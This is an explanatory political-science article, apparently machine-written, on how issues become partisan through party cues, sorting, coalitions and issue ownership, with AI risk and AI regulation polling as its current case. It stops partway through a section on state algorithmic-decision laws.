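# How new technology issues become partisan: party leaders' signals, issue ownership and the sorting of voters, with AI risk as the current case

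## What it means for an issue to become partisan

A political issue is partisan when supporters of different parties tend to hold different views on it. An issue can become partisan long after it enters public debate. O'Brian (2020), in *Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization*, compared American polls from the 1950s and 1960s with polls from 2016. In the earlier polls, a person's party barely predicted their opinion on abortion, gun control or defense spending. By 2016, Democrats and Republicans differed widely on all three. The risks of artificial intelligence (AI), from accidents and misuse to a loss of human control over very capable systems, are a newer issue that could become partisan in the same way.

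Political scientists usually explain how an issue becomes partisan as a series of steps. Leaders of the two parties take different sides. Voters learn where their own party stands and adopt its view. One party gains issue ownership, meaning a lasting public belief that it handles the issue better or cares about it more. Over time, voters' party and opinions come to match. The process can stop at any step, since leaders may agree with each other, or may disagree without most voters noticing. In a 2012 YouGov poll, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that about 40% of respondents did not know which party was more favourable to abortion rights, even though the parties had opposed each other on abortion for three decades.

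Two parties win nearly all American elections. The Democrats are more liberal, which in American usage means left of centre, and the Republicans are more conservative. Both were once what Fiorina calls "big tents" in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* (2016). The Democrats had a large conservative wing in the South, and the Republicans had a liberal one in the Northeast. Voters choose each party's candidates in primary elections. Up to 40% of the electorate claims no party. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for two years until Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026). President Trump, a Republican, remains in office.

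### Elites, party cues and salience

An elite, in this field, is a person or body whose public positions voters can learn from, regardless of wealth or merit. Elites include politicians, party officials, donors, interest groups and prominent media figures. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, even includes the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh among the leaders citizens may follow. It is hard to say how prominent someone must be to count. O'Brian treats Paul Weyrich, a founder of the religious right, as an elite, but in the late 1960s Weyrich was an obscure Senate aide.

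It is uncertain how much scientists and engineers contribute to making an issue partisan. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), a standard account of how opinion flows from leaders to the public, Zaller argued that science-minded experts played a leading part in originating party policies. Twenty years later he withdrew that claim and gave the role to interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians. On his revised account, an expert's warning about a technology does little to divide the parties until someone with a stake in a party takes it up.

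A party cue is a message that shows voters where a party or its leaders stand. It may be a platform, a vote in Congress or a remark by a president, and it need not contain an argument. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) cite an example from Zaller. Ordinary Republicans sharply reversed their opinion of wage and price controls when President Nixon, a Republican, imposed them in 1971.

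Salience is how much attention an issue gets from the public and the media. O'Brian measures it by the share of people who name an issue when pollsters ask for the country's most important problem. Civil rights reached 61% in the early 1960s, while abortion has never reached 3%, although it is among the most partisan issues in the country. High salience is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an issue to divide the parties.

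### The partisan gap, sorting and polarization

The partisan gap is the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who hold it, in percentage points. Macy and colleagues use the same measure on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppose each party has 100 voters, and 60 in each favour a rule requiring companies to test AI systems for safety before releasing them. Overall support is 60%, and the partisan gap is zero. Some years later, 80 Democrats and 40 Republicans favour the rule. Overall support is still 60%, but the gap is now 40 points. A newspaper that printed only the overall figure would report no change, but a Republican member of Congress would see that most of the party's voters had gone from favouring the rule to opposing it. One cannot tell from the totals whether 40 people changed their opinion and kept their party (conversion) or changed their party and kept their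 opinion (party switching).

Readers also need to know overall support to interpret the gap. If Democratic support had stayed at 60 percent and Republican support had dropped to 20 percent, the gap would again be 40 points, but a majority of the country would no longer support the rule.

The example shows sorting, the growing match between people's party and their opinions. Polarization occurs when opinions themselves move toward opposite extremes. Fiorina argues that the two are logically independent and illustrates this with an imaginary electorate of 300. The last column below gives the partisan gap for his numbers, based on the share of each party that is liberal.

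| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
| Polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | 100 points |

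In the second row, no one is left in the middle of the electorate, but the partisan gap is unchanged. The gap reaches its maximum in the third row, even though the overall distribution of opinion is the same as at the start. A wide partisan gap on AI would therefore be evidence of sorting. To show polarization, a survey would have to measure how strong or extreme people's views are, which a yes-or-no question about a rule cannot do.

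Fiorina and his critics agree that the American public has sorted, but they disagree about how far it has also polarized. Fiorina holds that it has only sorted. His later essay *Once More unto the Breach* shows that answers on health insurance, jobs, military spending and public services still clustered near the centre in 2020, as they had in 1984. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, calls sorting and polarization "two sides of the same phenomenon" and argues that Americans became more polarized as they became better sorted. Some of the research Fiorina cites gives his critics some support. Krasa and Polborn found that sorting dominated from 1976 to 2004 but that the two processes were about equally important in 2008.

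### Concern, policy support and trust in companies

"AI risk" can become partisan in at least three ways, and polls that mix them up will mislead.

Concern about a risk is a belief about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. People can come to agree on such beliefs even when the stakes for an industry are high. *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild, 2012) reports that the share of Americans who linked smoking to cancer rose from about half to nearly all between 1960 and 1990. That agreement did not settle how heavily to tax cigarettes or where to ban them.

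Whether people support a policy depends on their view of government as well as their view of the risk. Someone may think AI is dangerous and still oppose a federal licensing agency because they expect it to be incompetent or to protect the largest firms from competitors. People's opinions on different policies also tend to follow party lines. Zaller found that, among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey, 89% of those who wanted American troops to stay in Iraq did not favour government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. The two issues are unrelated, and he doubts that people reason their way from one to the other.

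Trust in AI companies is a judgement about particular people and firms. It can fall on both sides for different reasons, with one voter objecting to the concentration of wealth and another to the executives' politics. A person who distrusts the companies may also dismiss their warnings about catastrophe as advertising for a powerful product, and so worry less about catastrophe than someone who believes them.

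The partisan gap can be wide on one of these and close to zero on another. For example, two parties whose voters are equally worried can fight bitterly over who should regulate, and both sides may dislike the companies without agreeing on a bill.

### Why new technologies are a special case

Most people have a view on abortion or race before any politician speaks, and researchers often call these "easy" issues because voters need little instruction to form an opinion. By contrast, few people have a prior opinion about a new technology, and the facts are hard to judge, sometimes even for specialists. The parties' positions are also not yet known, so voters who would gladly follow their party cannot yet do so.

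The first two conditions make voters more likely to follow party cues. In an experiment described for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), cues had less influence on views of a policy when its ideological meaning was plain than when it was ambiguous. Democrats choosing between a sales tax and an income tax followed their party whichever tax it backed, but stopped doing so once the researchers told them that a sales tax is regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share of income from the poor. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, also find that information about a policy weakens the influence of the cue. Such information fits in a sentence for a tax, but nobody can give an equally short and settled account of what a rule on advanced AI would do, so party cues may stay influential for longer.

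Still, people are never entirely without prior opinions on a new issue. Macy and colleagues searched for issues on which Americans had no views, to watch partisan division form from nothing. Their final list included robot lawyers, a ban on cryptocurrencies and the use of genetic information, but every item they pretested showed some existing opinion or party alignment. People bring older attitudes toward business, government, religion or nature to a new technology, and some of those attitudes already differ by party.

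### Whether leaders or voters divide first

The main dispute about where the chain begins is over how much those older attitudes matter. Fiorina holds the leaders-first view, in which politicians and activists take sides and voters follow. His main example is abortion. Since the 1970s, the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, has asked in which of six circumstances a woman should be able to obtain a legal abortion. For four decades, respondents approved of about four on average. Delegates to the parties' national conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans separated only after 1992. Levendusky (2009), in *The Partisan Sort*, also attributes sorting to leaders defining their parties in increasingly polarized terms.

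In a strong version of this view, either party could end up on either side of an issue. Carmines and Stimson, whose 1989 book moved the field toward this view, held that either party's voters could have come to support the civil rights movement. By the same reasoning, either American party could become the one that favors caution about AI.

On the voters-first view, people's own values and interests divide them, and leaders take positions to win their votes. V. O. Key and E. E. Schattschneider explained party change this way in the mid-twentieth century, and O'Brian has revived the idea using old polls. He found that Americans with conservative views on race also tended to hold conservative views on women's rights as early as 1937, and on abortion and guns before the parties took distinct positions on either. When the parties split over civil rights in 1964, racial conservatives began moving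 to the Republicans and brought their other opinions with them. By the time abortion became salient, many of its opponents were already Republicans or could be won over. His article *Before Reagan* (2019) reports that by 1972 opposition to abortion was associated with voting Republican for president. Many founders of the anti-abortion movement were liberals who sought an alliance with the Democrats but failed to get one.

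Both accounts accept that party identification and opinion on abortion were almost unrelated until after the leaders had taken sides. But O'Brian objects that party identification was the wrong measure for the 1960s and 1970s, when the coalitions were already re-forming around race. The accounts conflict more sharply over people who do not know where the parties stand. Lenz found that opinions on abortion strongly predicted approval of President Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, but only among respondents who knew the parties' positions on abortion, as one would expect if people adopt combinations of views from leaders. O'Brian finds that racial and other policy attitudes go together even among people without such knowledge. Both findings can be right, because opinions on abortion and Afghanistan have no obvious connection except party, whereas attitudes to race and women's rights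 may share other causes.

Hochschild cites global warming as a case where the public did not follow a united elite. The share of Americans who said its effects had already begun fell from 61% in 2008 to 49% in 2011, while scientists' warnings grew stronger. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that voters follow their party's leaders, because the united elite consisted of scientists, and voters were also hearing from politicians who disagreed.

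A more damaging criticism comes from Zaller himself, who now grants that politicians follow latent opinion more often than his 1992 book allowed. Latent opinion means views that polls do not yet show but that events could awaken. In 1963, for example, President Kennedy acted on his belief that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although no poll showed that they cared that much. If leaders choose their cues by guessing what voters will want, then some of what looks like leaders shaping opinion is leaders anticipating it. Zaller still calls his revised account "largely top-down".

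In O'Brian's account, latent divisions shape party leaders' signals, which then deepen those divisions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington research organisation, he used an economics term to describe politicians as "price takers" while an issue is new, and said that parties drive opinion more once their positions have settled.

If voters take their positions from party leaders, opinion on AI should show little partisan gap until prominent Democrats and Republicans openly disagree, and the gap should then appear first among people who follow politics closely. If leaders instead follow divisions that already exist among voters, worry about AI should already correlate with other attitudes that separate the parties, even among people who don't know either party's position on AI.

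## Why party leaders take opposite sides on a new issue

Politicians often have good reason to avoid a party fight over a new issue, because a firm stand that pleases some of their supporters will drive away others. Political scientists disagree mainly about who moves first when leaders take opposite sides anyway. Some say it is members of Congress, while others say it is the organised groups that supply a party's money and volunteers, the president, or politicians who keep losing on the old issues.

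### Issue evolution and the case of race

In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) set out the theory that their 1989 book made famous. Most policy issues, they observe, interest only specialists and the people directly affected. Occasionally one becomes so contentious and lasts so long that it changes what the parties stand for, a process they call issue evolution.

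The process begins when party leaders move apart. Voters then have to notice that the parties differ, which Carmines and Stimson call clarity. Noticing alone doesn't overcome old party loyalties, so people with strong views on the issue must also come to like one party more and the other less. The opinions of ordinary Democrats and Republicans separate only after this happens. Part of the separation comes in a burst, the "critical moment", and the rest comes slowly as young voters replace old ones.

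They studied racial desegregation by scoring members of Congress on roll-call votes about race from 1945 to 1980 and comparing the party averages. At first the Republicans, the party of Lincoln, were more liberal on race, and the Democrats had a large segregationist wing in the South. In the 1958 elections liberal Democrats replaced many racially liberal Republican senators from the North, and the gap between the parties began to shrink the next year. By 1980 the parties had switched positions, and even southern Democrats were less conservative on race than Republicans as a whole.

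Voters were slow to see a difference between the parties on civil rights. A 1960 survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. About 23% named the Democrats, 21% named the Republicans and 56% saw no difference. That year, the most racially liberal quarter of respondents and the most conservative quarter liked the two parties about equally. Both patterns changed around 1964, when President Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act and Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, opposed it.

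Carmines and Stimson tested the order of events by checking whether yearly changes in one series predicted later changes in another. Shifts in Senate voting predicted shifts in the match between voters' party and their racial views four years later, and shifts in House voting predicted them two years later. Votes in the two chambers together reduced the unexplained variation in that match by 34%. Voters' feelings about the parties reduced it by 57%, and once the model included those feelings, votes in Congress had no separate effect. One would expect this result if leaders' positions affect voters' alignment only by changing how people feel about the parties.

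The data behind these figures are thin. Carmines and Stimson had 15 surveys, assumed that perceptions and feelings did not change between elections, and filled some gaps with people's memories of which party they used to support. The four-year lag is only the interval between two events, the Senate's shift in 1959 and President Kennedy's embrace of the civil rights movement's programme in 1963. The lag could be much shorter or longer for another issue.

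The theory also describes what happens after leaders divide better than it explains why they divide. Carmines and Stimson compare the process to natural selection. Leaders take many positions, and voters ignore most of them but occasionally respond to one because it suits the moment. Leaders act first but do not control the result, which is "almost unknowable" in advance.

### An earlier start than 1958

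Eric Schickler disputes this timing in *Racial Realignment*, his history of American liberalism from 1932 to 1965. He argues that the change began in the states rather than in Washington, among ordinary voters and mid-level party figures, and that much of the important work was done by the mid-1940s.

*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) summarizes evidence that activists and mid-level officials at state Democratic conventions began taking stands for civil rights in the 1940s. In Congress, the Democrats who most supported civil rights in that decade came from districts with many union members, not from those with many Black residents. Union leaders knew that supporting civil rights could drive the South out of the party. In 1952 the president of the United Auto Workers said that if the South chose to leave over the issue, it should be allowed to go.

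Both sets of findings can be accurate. Carmines and Stimson averaged all the Democrats in a chamber, so southern segregationists would have masked a change among northern members. Most voters still saw no difference between the parties in 1960, which fits the later steps of the theory. Schickler's findings are stronger evidence against the idea that national politicians were still free to choose a side in 1964. By then, unions and liberal activists had been pressing the Democrats for about twenty years, and a conservative movement was taking over the Republican Party.

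Union presidents and state party officials are elites too, so a process that starts with them is still "elite-first". Schickler's claim about ordinary voters departs further from Carmines and Stimson's account, and O'Brian's early polls on race and other issues support it.

### Parties as coalitions of groups

Bawn, Zaller and colleagues draw a general theory from such cases. They see a party as a coalition of interest groups and activists, whom they call policy demanders, and politicians as largely the coalition's agents.

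The logic of the coalition comes from a simple model of a legislature. Suppose three legislators each propose a bill that gives their own district 3 units of benefit and takes 1 unit from each of the other two. If everyone votes on each bill separately, every bill fails by two votes to one and every district gets zero. If all three bills pass, each district gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. But if two legislators agree to pass their own bills and block the third, their districts each get 3 − 1 = 2, while the third district loses 2. Members of a lasting alliance therefore do better than they would under separate votes, even if they care nothing for each other's bills.

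Bawn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nominations. Shepherds who want a tariff on wool and teachers who want new schools can do better by backing one candidate who will deliver both. A group that lobbies a sitting politician cannot easily see whether that politician is working for it behind the scenes. Before a nomination, several candidates compete for the group's help, so it can choose one who has already shown commitment.

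This arrangement would fail if voters punished every departure from what they wanted. Bawn and colleagues argue that voters cannot do so because of an "electoral blind spot", a range of positions that most people cannot tell apart. Within that range, a party can serve its groups while losing few votes. They cite a survey of voters in the 2000 presidential election in which, after an adjustment for lucky guesses, 62% knew that George W. Bush was more conservative than Al Gore, and only 42% knew that he wanted tighter limits on abortion.

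The party whose groups have a stake in a new issue will therefore usually take it up. In 1947 Joe Martin, the Republican Speaker of the House, had some sympathy for a bill against employment discrimination, but he explained that his party would not pass it because industrialists who funded the party would stop contributing. On this account, the Republicans' move away from civil rights began with objections from a group already in the party, well before the party had many southern votes to win.

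A group can also enter a party from outside. Karol (2023), in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?*, traces this process through gay rights. A few politicians form ties with the group, and their support attracts more of its members to the party. As their numbers grow, other politicians have a reason to follow. The congresswoman who introduced the first gay rights bill in 1974 thought the issue was dangerous, so she did not seek co-sponsors. Over the next four years, fewer than a tenth of House Democrats co-sponsored such bills. Activists slowly became established in the Democratic coalition, as religious conservatives did in the Republican one. Democratic politicians changed their positions, while most Republicans kept theirs.

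Public opinion alone cannot explain why party leaders take opposite sides, as Karol shows by comparing senators from the same state. In 2003–04, thirteen states had one senator from each party. The main gay rights lobby, the Human Rights Campaign, gave the median Democrat among them a rating of 75% and the median Republican zero. By 2019–20, nine such states remained, and the medians were 87% and zero. Both senators from each state faced the same voters in general elections. They faced different voters in primaries, but those voters' views don't explain the Republican position either. Surveys showed that 55% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage when House Republicans voted against it by 169 to 39.

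McCarty and Schickler (2018), in *On the Theory of Parties*, object that the theory rarely predicts which groups will join together, a gap that matters for new issues. Almost any winning coalition could give way to another, because the losers can usually offer one of its members a better deal. McCarty and Schickler also think the theory leaves too little room for politicians and voters to act on their own. Its best-known prediction, that the groups in a party settle on a presidential nominee before the primaries, failed for both Barack Obama and Donald Trump.

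Hans Noel's research partly explains which groups become allies. He compared the combinations of views held by political commentators with those of the parties, and found that commentators were already divided into today's liberal and conservative camps in the 1950s, when those camps still cut across party lines. The parties later reorganised to match them. Writers who argue that two causes belong together may therefore prepare an alliance long before any party adopts it.

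### When the president takes a side

A president may divide the parties much faster than groups and commentators, who work over decades, and may do so even on issues where neither party had a settled view. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), Frances Lee argues that this happens because the president is the most visible member of a party. Members of that party tend to benefit when the president succeeds. Members of the other party get little credit and may suffer for it, so they have a reason to vote against the president's proposal even when they don't object to its content.

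Lee tested this on Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Presidents tend to push proposals that liberals and conservatives would have fought over anyway, so she controlled for the content of each issue and analysed ideologically divisive votes separately. Even so, the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda than on other items.

Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) reports her figures for "nonideological" issues, those on which the two sides had no clear positions. About 39% of these issues ended in party-line votes, but the share rose to 56% when the president took a position. Presidential initiatives had also grown from about 15% of Senate votes in the early 1980s to 25%, according to the article. It raises the possibility that polarization also forces presidents to take public stands.

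Controlling for subject matter cannot remove every difference between the bills that presidents adopt and the ones they leave alone. For example, a president might step in just as a dispute is intensifying. The 17-point difference is therefore probably an upper estimate of the effect of a president's involvement alone, at least for the Senate of that period.

Congress has since become more partisan. In 2025, when a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other, House Republicans voted with their party an average of 95% of the time, House Democrats 93% and Senate Democrats 92%, according to Roll Call's *Vote Studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026). Because members nearly always vote with their party once a vote divides the two, much depends on whether it divides them. The White House has had many chances to influence that. Roll Call's *Vote Studies 2025*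 (2026) counts 94 formal statements of the president's position on legislation during the year, a much faster rate than in Trump's first term.

### Issue entrepreneurs

Politicians out of power have a different motive. If they keep losing on the issues that currently divide the parties, they can try to raise one that divides the winners. Carmines and Stimson expected the losing side in a two-party system to do this, and the political scientist William Riker built a theory of political strategy on the same idea.

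*Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition* (Hobolt and de Vries, 2015) adapted this idea to countries with many parties. It defines an issue entrepreneur as a party that campaigns on a neglected issue and takes a position well away from the mainstream. This is risky because it can repel existing voters, split the party and put off future coalition partners. A party that regularly enters government has much more to lose than one that has never governed, has just lost votes or sits far from the centre.

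Hobolt and de Vries tested the theory on European integration, which mainstream parties in western Europe had long supported and seldom argued about. They studied 160 parties in 14 countries from 1984 to 2006. Experts rated how important the issue was to each party on a five-point scale and how favourable the party was to integration on a seven-point scale. Hobolt and de Vries then multiplied importance by the party's distance from the average position. For example, a party that scored 4 for importance and stood 2 points on the sceptical side of the average would get 8.

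Losing parties were the most likely to become issue entrepreneurs, but they raised the issue only when they expected it to win votes and were united on it. A divided party sends voters conflicting messages and gains little from drawing attention to the issue. Hobolt and de Vries suggest that immigration followed the same pattern. In the Netherlands, mainstream parties were reluctant to emphasise immigration, and the outsider Pim Fortuyn used it after 2001 to win voters from both the moderate right and the left.

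The United States has no equivalent of the small European parties that gain seats by raising neglected issues. An American politician who wants to raise such an issue would more naturally do so in a primary, against the leaders of their own party. The issue might then divide a party internally first, and it would divide the two parties from each other only if such challengers won in one party and not the other.

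### Whether attention itself causes division

Many bills pass Congress with votes from both parties, and most of those attract little notice. Commentators call this pattern "Secret Congress", and some advocates conclude that they should keep an issue quiet to protect it from partisanship. This could work. If the president has not claimed a bill, the other party cannot deny the president a victory by blocking it. If few voters are watching, a challenger gains little by starting a fight. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which one party seldom has.

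That last reason applies to famous bills as well as obscure ones. In *Nonparty Government*, James Curry and Frances Lee identified the main legislative priorities of each majority party in Congress from 1985 to 2016. Majorities often failed to achieve them, and usually had the minority's help when they succeeded. Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?* reports that only 10 of 254 priorities, or 4%, became clear successes without support from the minority party and its top leaders. The majority had chosen to promote these goals, so bipartisan lawmaking cannot depend entirely on bills being obscure.

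Partisan division may also attract attention, rather than result from it. A discussion with Lee in the Niskanen Center's *2021 will feature closely divided Congress and a new president* suggests that much policymaking gets less attention because the parties aren't fighting over it. If journalists mostly cover fights, bills that get little coverage will look more bipartisan than those that get a lot, even if publicity doesn't change anyone's vote.

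Some prominent issues have not divided Congress by party. In 2024, an election year, Congress approved military aid to Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan and a forced sale of the video app TikTok with wide support from both parties. It did so despite popular resistance within each party, according to the Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan*. In 2025, President Trump opposed a heavily covered bill on the files from the federal investigation into Jeffrey Epstein. According to Roll Call, he told House Republicans to support it once its backers were clearly going to force a vote.

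Parties can also move further apart on an issue that gets little attention. Carmines and Stimson found that Democrats and Republicans continued to diverge on race during the 1970s, after the issue had lost its prominence. Abortion also divided the two parties, though it never became prominent.

A better test would compare places where attention differs for reasons unrelated to politics. Cohen, Noel and Zaller came close to this in a study of House elections, described by Bawn and colleagues. Some congressional districts match a television market closely, so local news covers their representative. Others share a market with ten or twenty districts, and their voters hear much less. In ordinary midterm elections, members with extreme voting records faced little electoral risk in either kind of district. In 1994, when voters turned sharply against the Democrats, extreme Democrats were at much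 greater risk where district and market matched. The study measured attention to politicians rather than to issues, but it is evidence against the idea that public attention always pushes the parties apart, because here attention gave politicians a reason to stay near the centre.

The evidence fits the narrower claim that publicity is dangerous when it gives one party a reason to want the other defeated, as when a president adopts a bill. Keeping quiet offers little protection from organised groups, which follow amendments that the public never hears about. If Bawn and colleagues are right, public inattention even helps these groups, because it lets a party take their side without losing votes for it at the next election.

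### Issues that split both parties

Karol notes that when gun control, abortion and the environment reached Congress, each had supporters and opponents in both parties. Guns and the environment divided rural from urban areas, and abortion divided religious denominations. All three later became partisan, but the accounts differ on what to expect from the next such issue.

Carmines and Stimson's theory implies that most issues that divide leaders within each party will stay dormant, because voters see no difference between the parties. The sign of change would be one wing of a party losing its seats, as northern Republicans did in 1958. The theory gives no way to predict which wing will lose.

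In the coalition account, a party's position on a new issue depends on the groups that support the party. If a rule on AI mainly threatened the jobs of union members, the Democrats would have a reason to take it up. If it set technology investors against religious conservatives inside the Republican coalition, that party would stay split until one side gained control of nominations or left. Karol's 2009 book also describes "groupless" issues, on which no important group has a stake and politicians are free to experiment. Leaders who want to change their party's position may still struggle to bring the rest of the party along. *Coordination and Party Change in the United States* (2020) notes that American parties are decentralised, and questions whether the tools leaders use to keep members in line can explain how a party changes position.

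Hobolt and de Vries argue that a party divided on an issue has good reason to avoid it, so when both parties are divided, both tend to stay silent. This is most likely to change when one party unites while the other remains divided, because the united party can then raise the issue to its rival's disadvantage.

Lee's findings suggest that an issue could divide the parties sooner than that. If a president made the issue a personal cause, members of both parties would have a reason to set aside their own views of the policy, and the parties could split in Congress before any group had changed sides or any wing had lost its seats.

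## How a party comes to own an issue

Few voters follow the details when party leaders take opposite sides on an issue, but many have a general sense that they can trust Republicans more on crime and Democrats more on health care. The British scholars Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the term "issue ownership" for such reputations in 1983, and John Petrocik later popularized it in the study of American elections.

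In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, Petrocik (1996) argued that campaigns matter because they set the criteria by which voters choose between candidates. Suppose a voter trusts Republicans more on crime and Democrats more on health care. The Republican candidate can win that vote by making the election about crime, and the Democrat by making it about health care, without changing the voter's opinion of either party. Candidates should therefore emphasise the issues their party owns.

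The evidence that parties emphasise different issues is mixed, according to Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013). Some studies find that they do, while others find that candidates converge on whatever voters care about most, perhaps because a candidate can hardly ignore a recession even if the other party has a better reputation on the economy.

### How surveys measure ownership

Pollsters usually ask which party is "better able to handle" an issue. Egan counts more than 6,000 such questions in national polls over four decades. Pollsters leave specific policies out of the question so that people can answer it without knowing what either party proposes. But "handle" is vague. One person may mean that a party gets better results, and another that it cares more.

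A party can lead on this question without owning the issue. Petrocik et al. (2003), in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, argue that neither party automatically owns the state of the economy, the country's security or the conduct of officials. Good times help the party in power on these issues, while a recession or a scandal helps its rival. Egan, however, counts national security as a Republican issue.

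Egan also limits ownership to what he calls consensus issues, where nearly everyone shares the goal, such as clean air or safe streets. A party known for pursuing such a goal improves its reputation with almost everyone. Americans disagree about the goals of abortion and gun policy, so a party known for its stand on either issue attracts some voters and repels others.

### Why voters credit one party

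Egan tested three explanations. Voters might prefer the owning party's policies, have seen the party get better results, or have noticed that it gives the issue more attention.

A party doesn't come to own an issue by having the more popular policies on it. In the decades Egan studied, the typical voter was more likely to agree with Republicans on jobs and with Democrats on foreign policy, the reverse of what the parties' reputations would suggest. Better results in office don't explain ownership either. When a party held power, Egan found no detectable improvement in national conditions on the issues it owned, and most people pay too little attention to measures of those conditions to assign credit or blame.

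The evidence supported the third explanation. In forty years of surveys, leaders and ordinary supporters of each party ranked the issues their party owned above others. When a party won power, it also passed major laws and spent federal money on those issues.

Taxes are one example. Republicans used to care more about balancing budgets than about cutting taxes. In the 1970s anti-tax activists allied with the party, which later led large tax cuts in 1981, 1986, 2001 and 2003. In polls from 1981 to 2012, the public consistently rated Republicans better than Democrats on taxes, even after President Clinton, a Democrat, tried to cut taxes for families with children. Cutting taxes had been popular long before either party took it up. In nearly every Gallup poll on the question since 1947, a majority of Americans had said their federal income tax was too high.

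A party may also emphasise an issue because voters already trust the party on it, so priorities and reputation probably reinforce each other. On taxes, though, Republicans seem to have changed their priorities first.

Egan found that most issues had the same owner when he wrote as in the 1970s, and several still do. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, *Party Handling of Issues*, Democrats led by 18 points on the environment and 15 on health care, and Republicans led by 15 on crime. But the parties were almost level on taxes, with Democrats at 31% and Republicans at 32%. This suggests that even a reputation built over decades can weaken, though one poll cannot show that Republicans have permanently lost their advantage on taxes.

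Ownership can also make a party less responsive to the public. In a CNN survey in April 2012, 72% of Americans favoured a tax rate of at least 30% on people earning $1 million or more a year. House Republicans refused to consider it. All but six of their 242 members had signed an activist group's pledge against raising income tax rates. If one party came to own AI safety, its politicians might listen more to activists than to voters who had doubts about a particular rule.

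### Being associated with an issue and being trusted on it

People can associate a party with an issue without thinking that it would handle the issue well. Survey researchers usually ask about the parties' competence, but if Egan is right, the answers mostly reflect what each party is known to care about.

The difference matters for AI because AI policy involves goals that can conflict. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 55% said President Trump prioritizes innovation in AI over safety, and 13% said he prioritizes safety. Asked about their own priority, 76% of respondents chose safety, including 73% of Republicans. Only 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, and 52% disapproved.

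Many voters therefore associate the president with AI innovation without trusting him on AI policy. Republican respondents were less critical, with 40% approving, 18% disapproving and 42% unsure. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57% of respondents said Trump had handled AI poorly, 7 points more than in March, and 23% said he had handled it well.

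One party could come to own AI innovation while the other owned AI safety. Safety looks like a consensus issue in Egan's sense, because large majorities of both parties' voters put it first. But the survey question probably overstates the agreement, because it offers two attractive goals and mentions no costs.

### How a new issue becomes attached to an old one

A new technology has no history of laws and spending from which voters could infer the parties' priorities, but politicians can make it partisan by treating it as part of an issue that one party already owns. If Congress discusses AI mainly as a military contest with China, the subject falls under national security, which Egan counts as a Republican issue. A debate about the electricity and water that data centres use would fall under the environment, which he counts as Democratic.

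Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) examines this process in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can set the parties against each other. These include how people define the problem (as secrecy or discrimination, for instance), which policy tool they propose (such as a duty to inform customers or a ban), and who takes part, since legislators trust some witnesses more than others.

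The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem in which the debate takes place. A subsystem is an established area of policy, such as criminal justice or education, with its own participants, usual arguments and preferred remedies. AI could belong to many subsystems, so advocates have some choice. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the most favourable one "subsystem shopping". It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, except that advocates choose which policy area the issue belongs to rather than which institution, such as a court or a legislature, handles it.

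In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states responded. The two parties gave similar answers to general questions. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that would be easy to address. Across both parties, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately.

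The parties disagreed more about the role of government. Formal regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Among Republicans, 53% wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal regulation, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves.

Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about uses of AI connected with older disputes. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. For self-driving cars, they were nearly the same, at 28% and 31%.

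Jacobson and colleagues also analyzed the answers of the 91 legislators who had responded to all twelve selected questions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that best account for differences among respondents. The main combination contrasted enthusiasm for innovation with concern about ethics and support for regulation. It accounted for 54% of the variation in answers and had little to do with party. A second combination, which was related to party, accounted for 21%. Legislators therefore already disagreed about AI, but much of the disagreement was within the parties.

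### Transparency and racial bias in three states

Jacobson and colleagues examined laws on software that makes or informs decisions about people. Some passed with support from both parties, and one passed on a party-line vote. Bipartisan support depended heavily on whether legislators were discussing transparency or racial bias.

Idaho's 2019 bill covered pretrial risk assessment, in which software helps a court decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. One legislator who opposed the bill denied that the problem existed. A representative of defence lawyers called the bias problem theoretical and said the existing cash bail system was the real source of unfairness.

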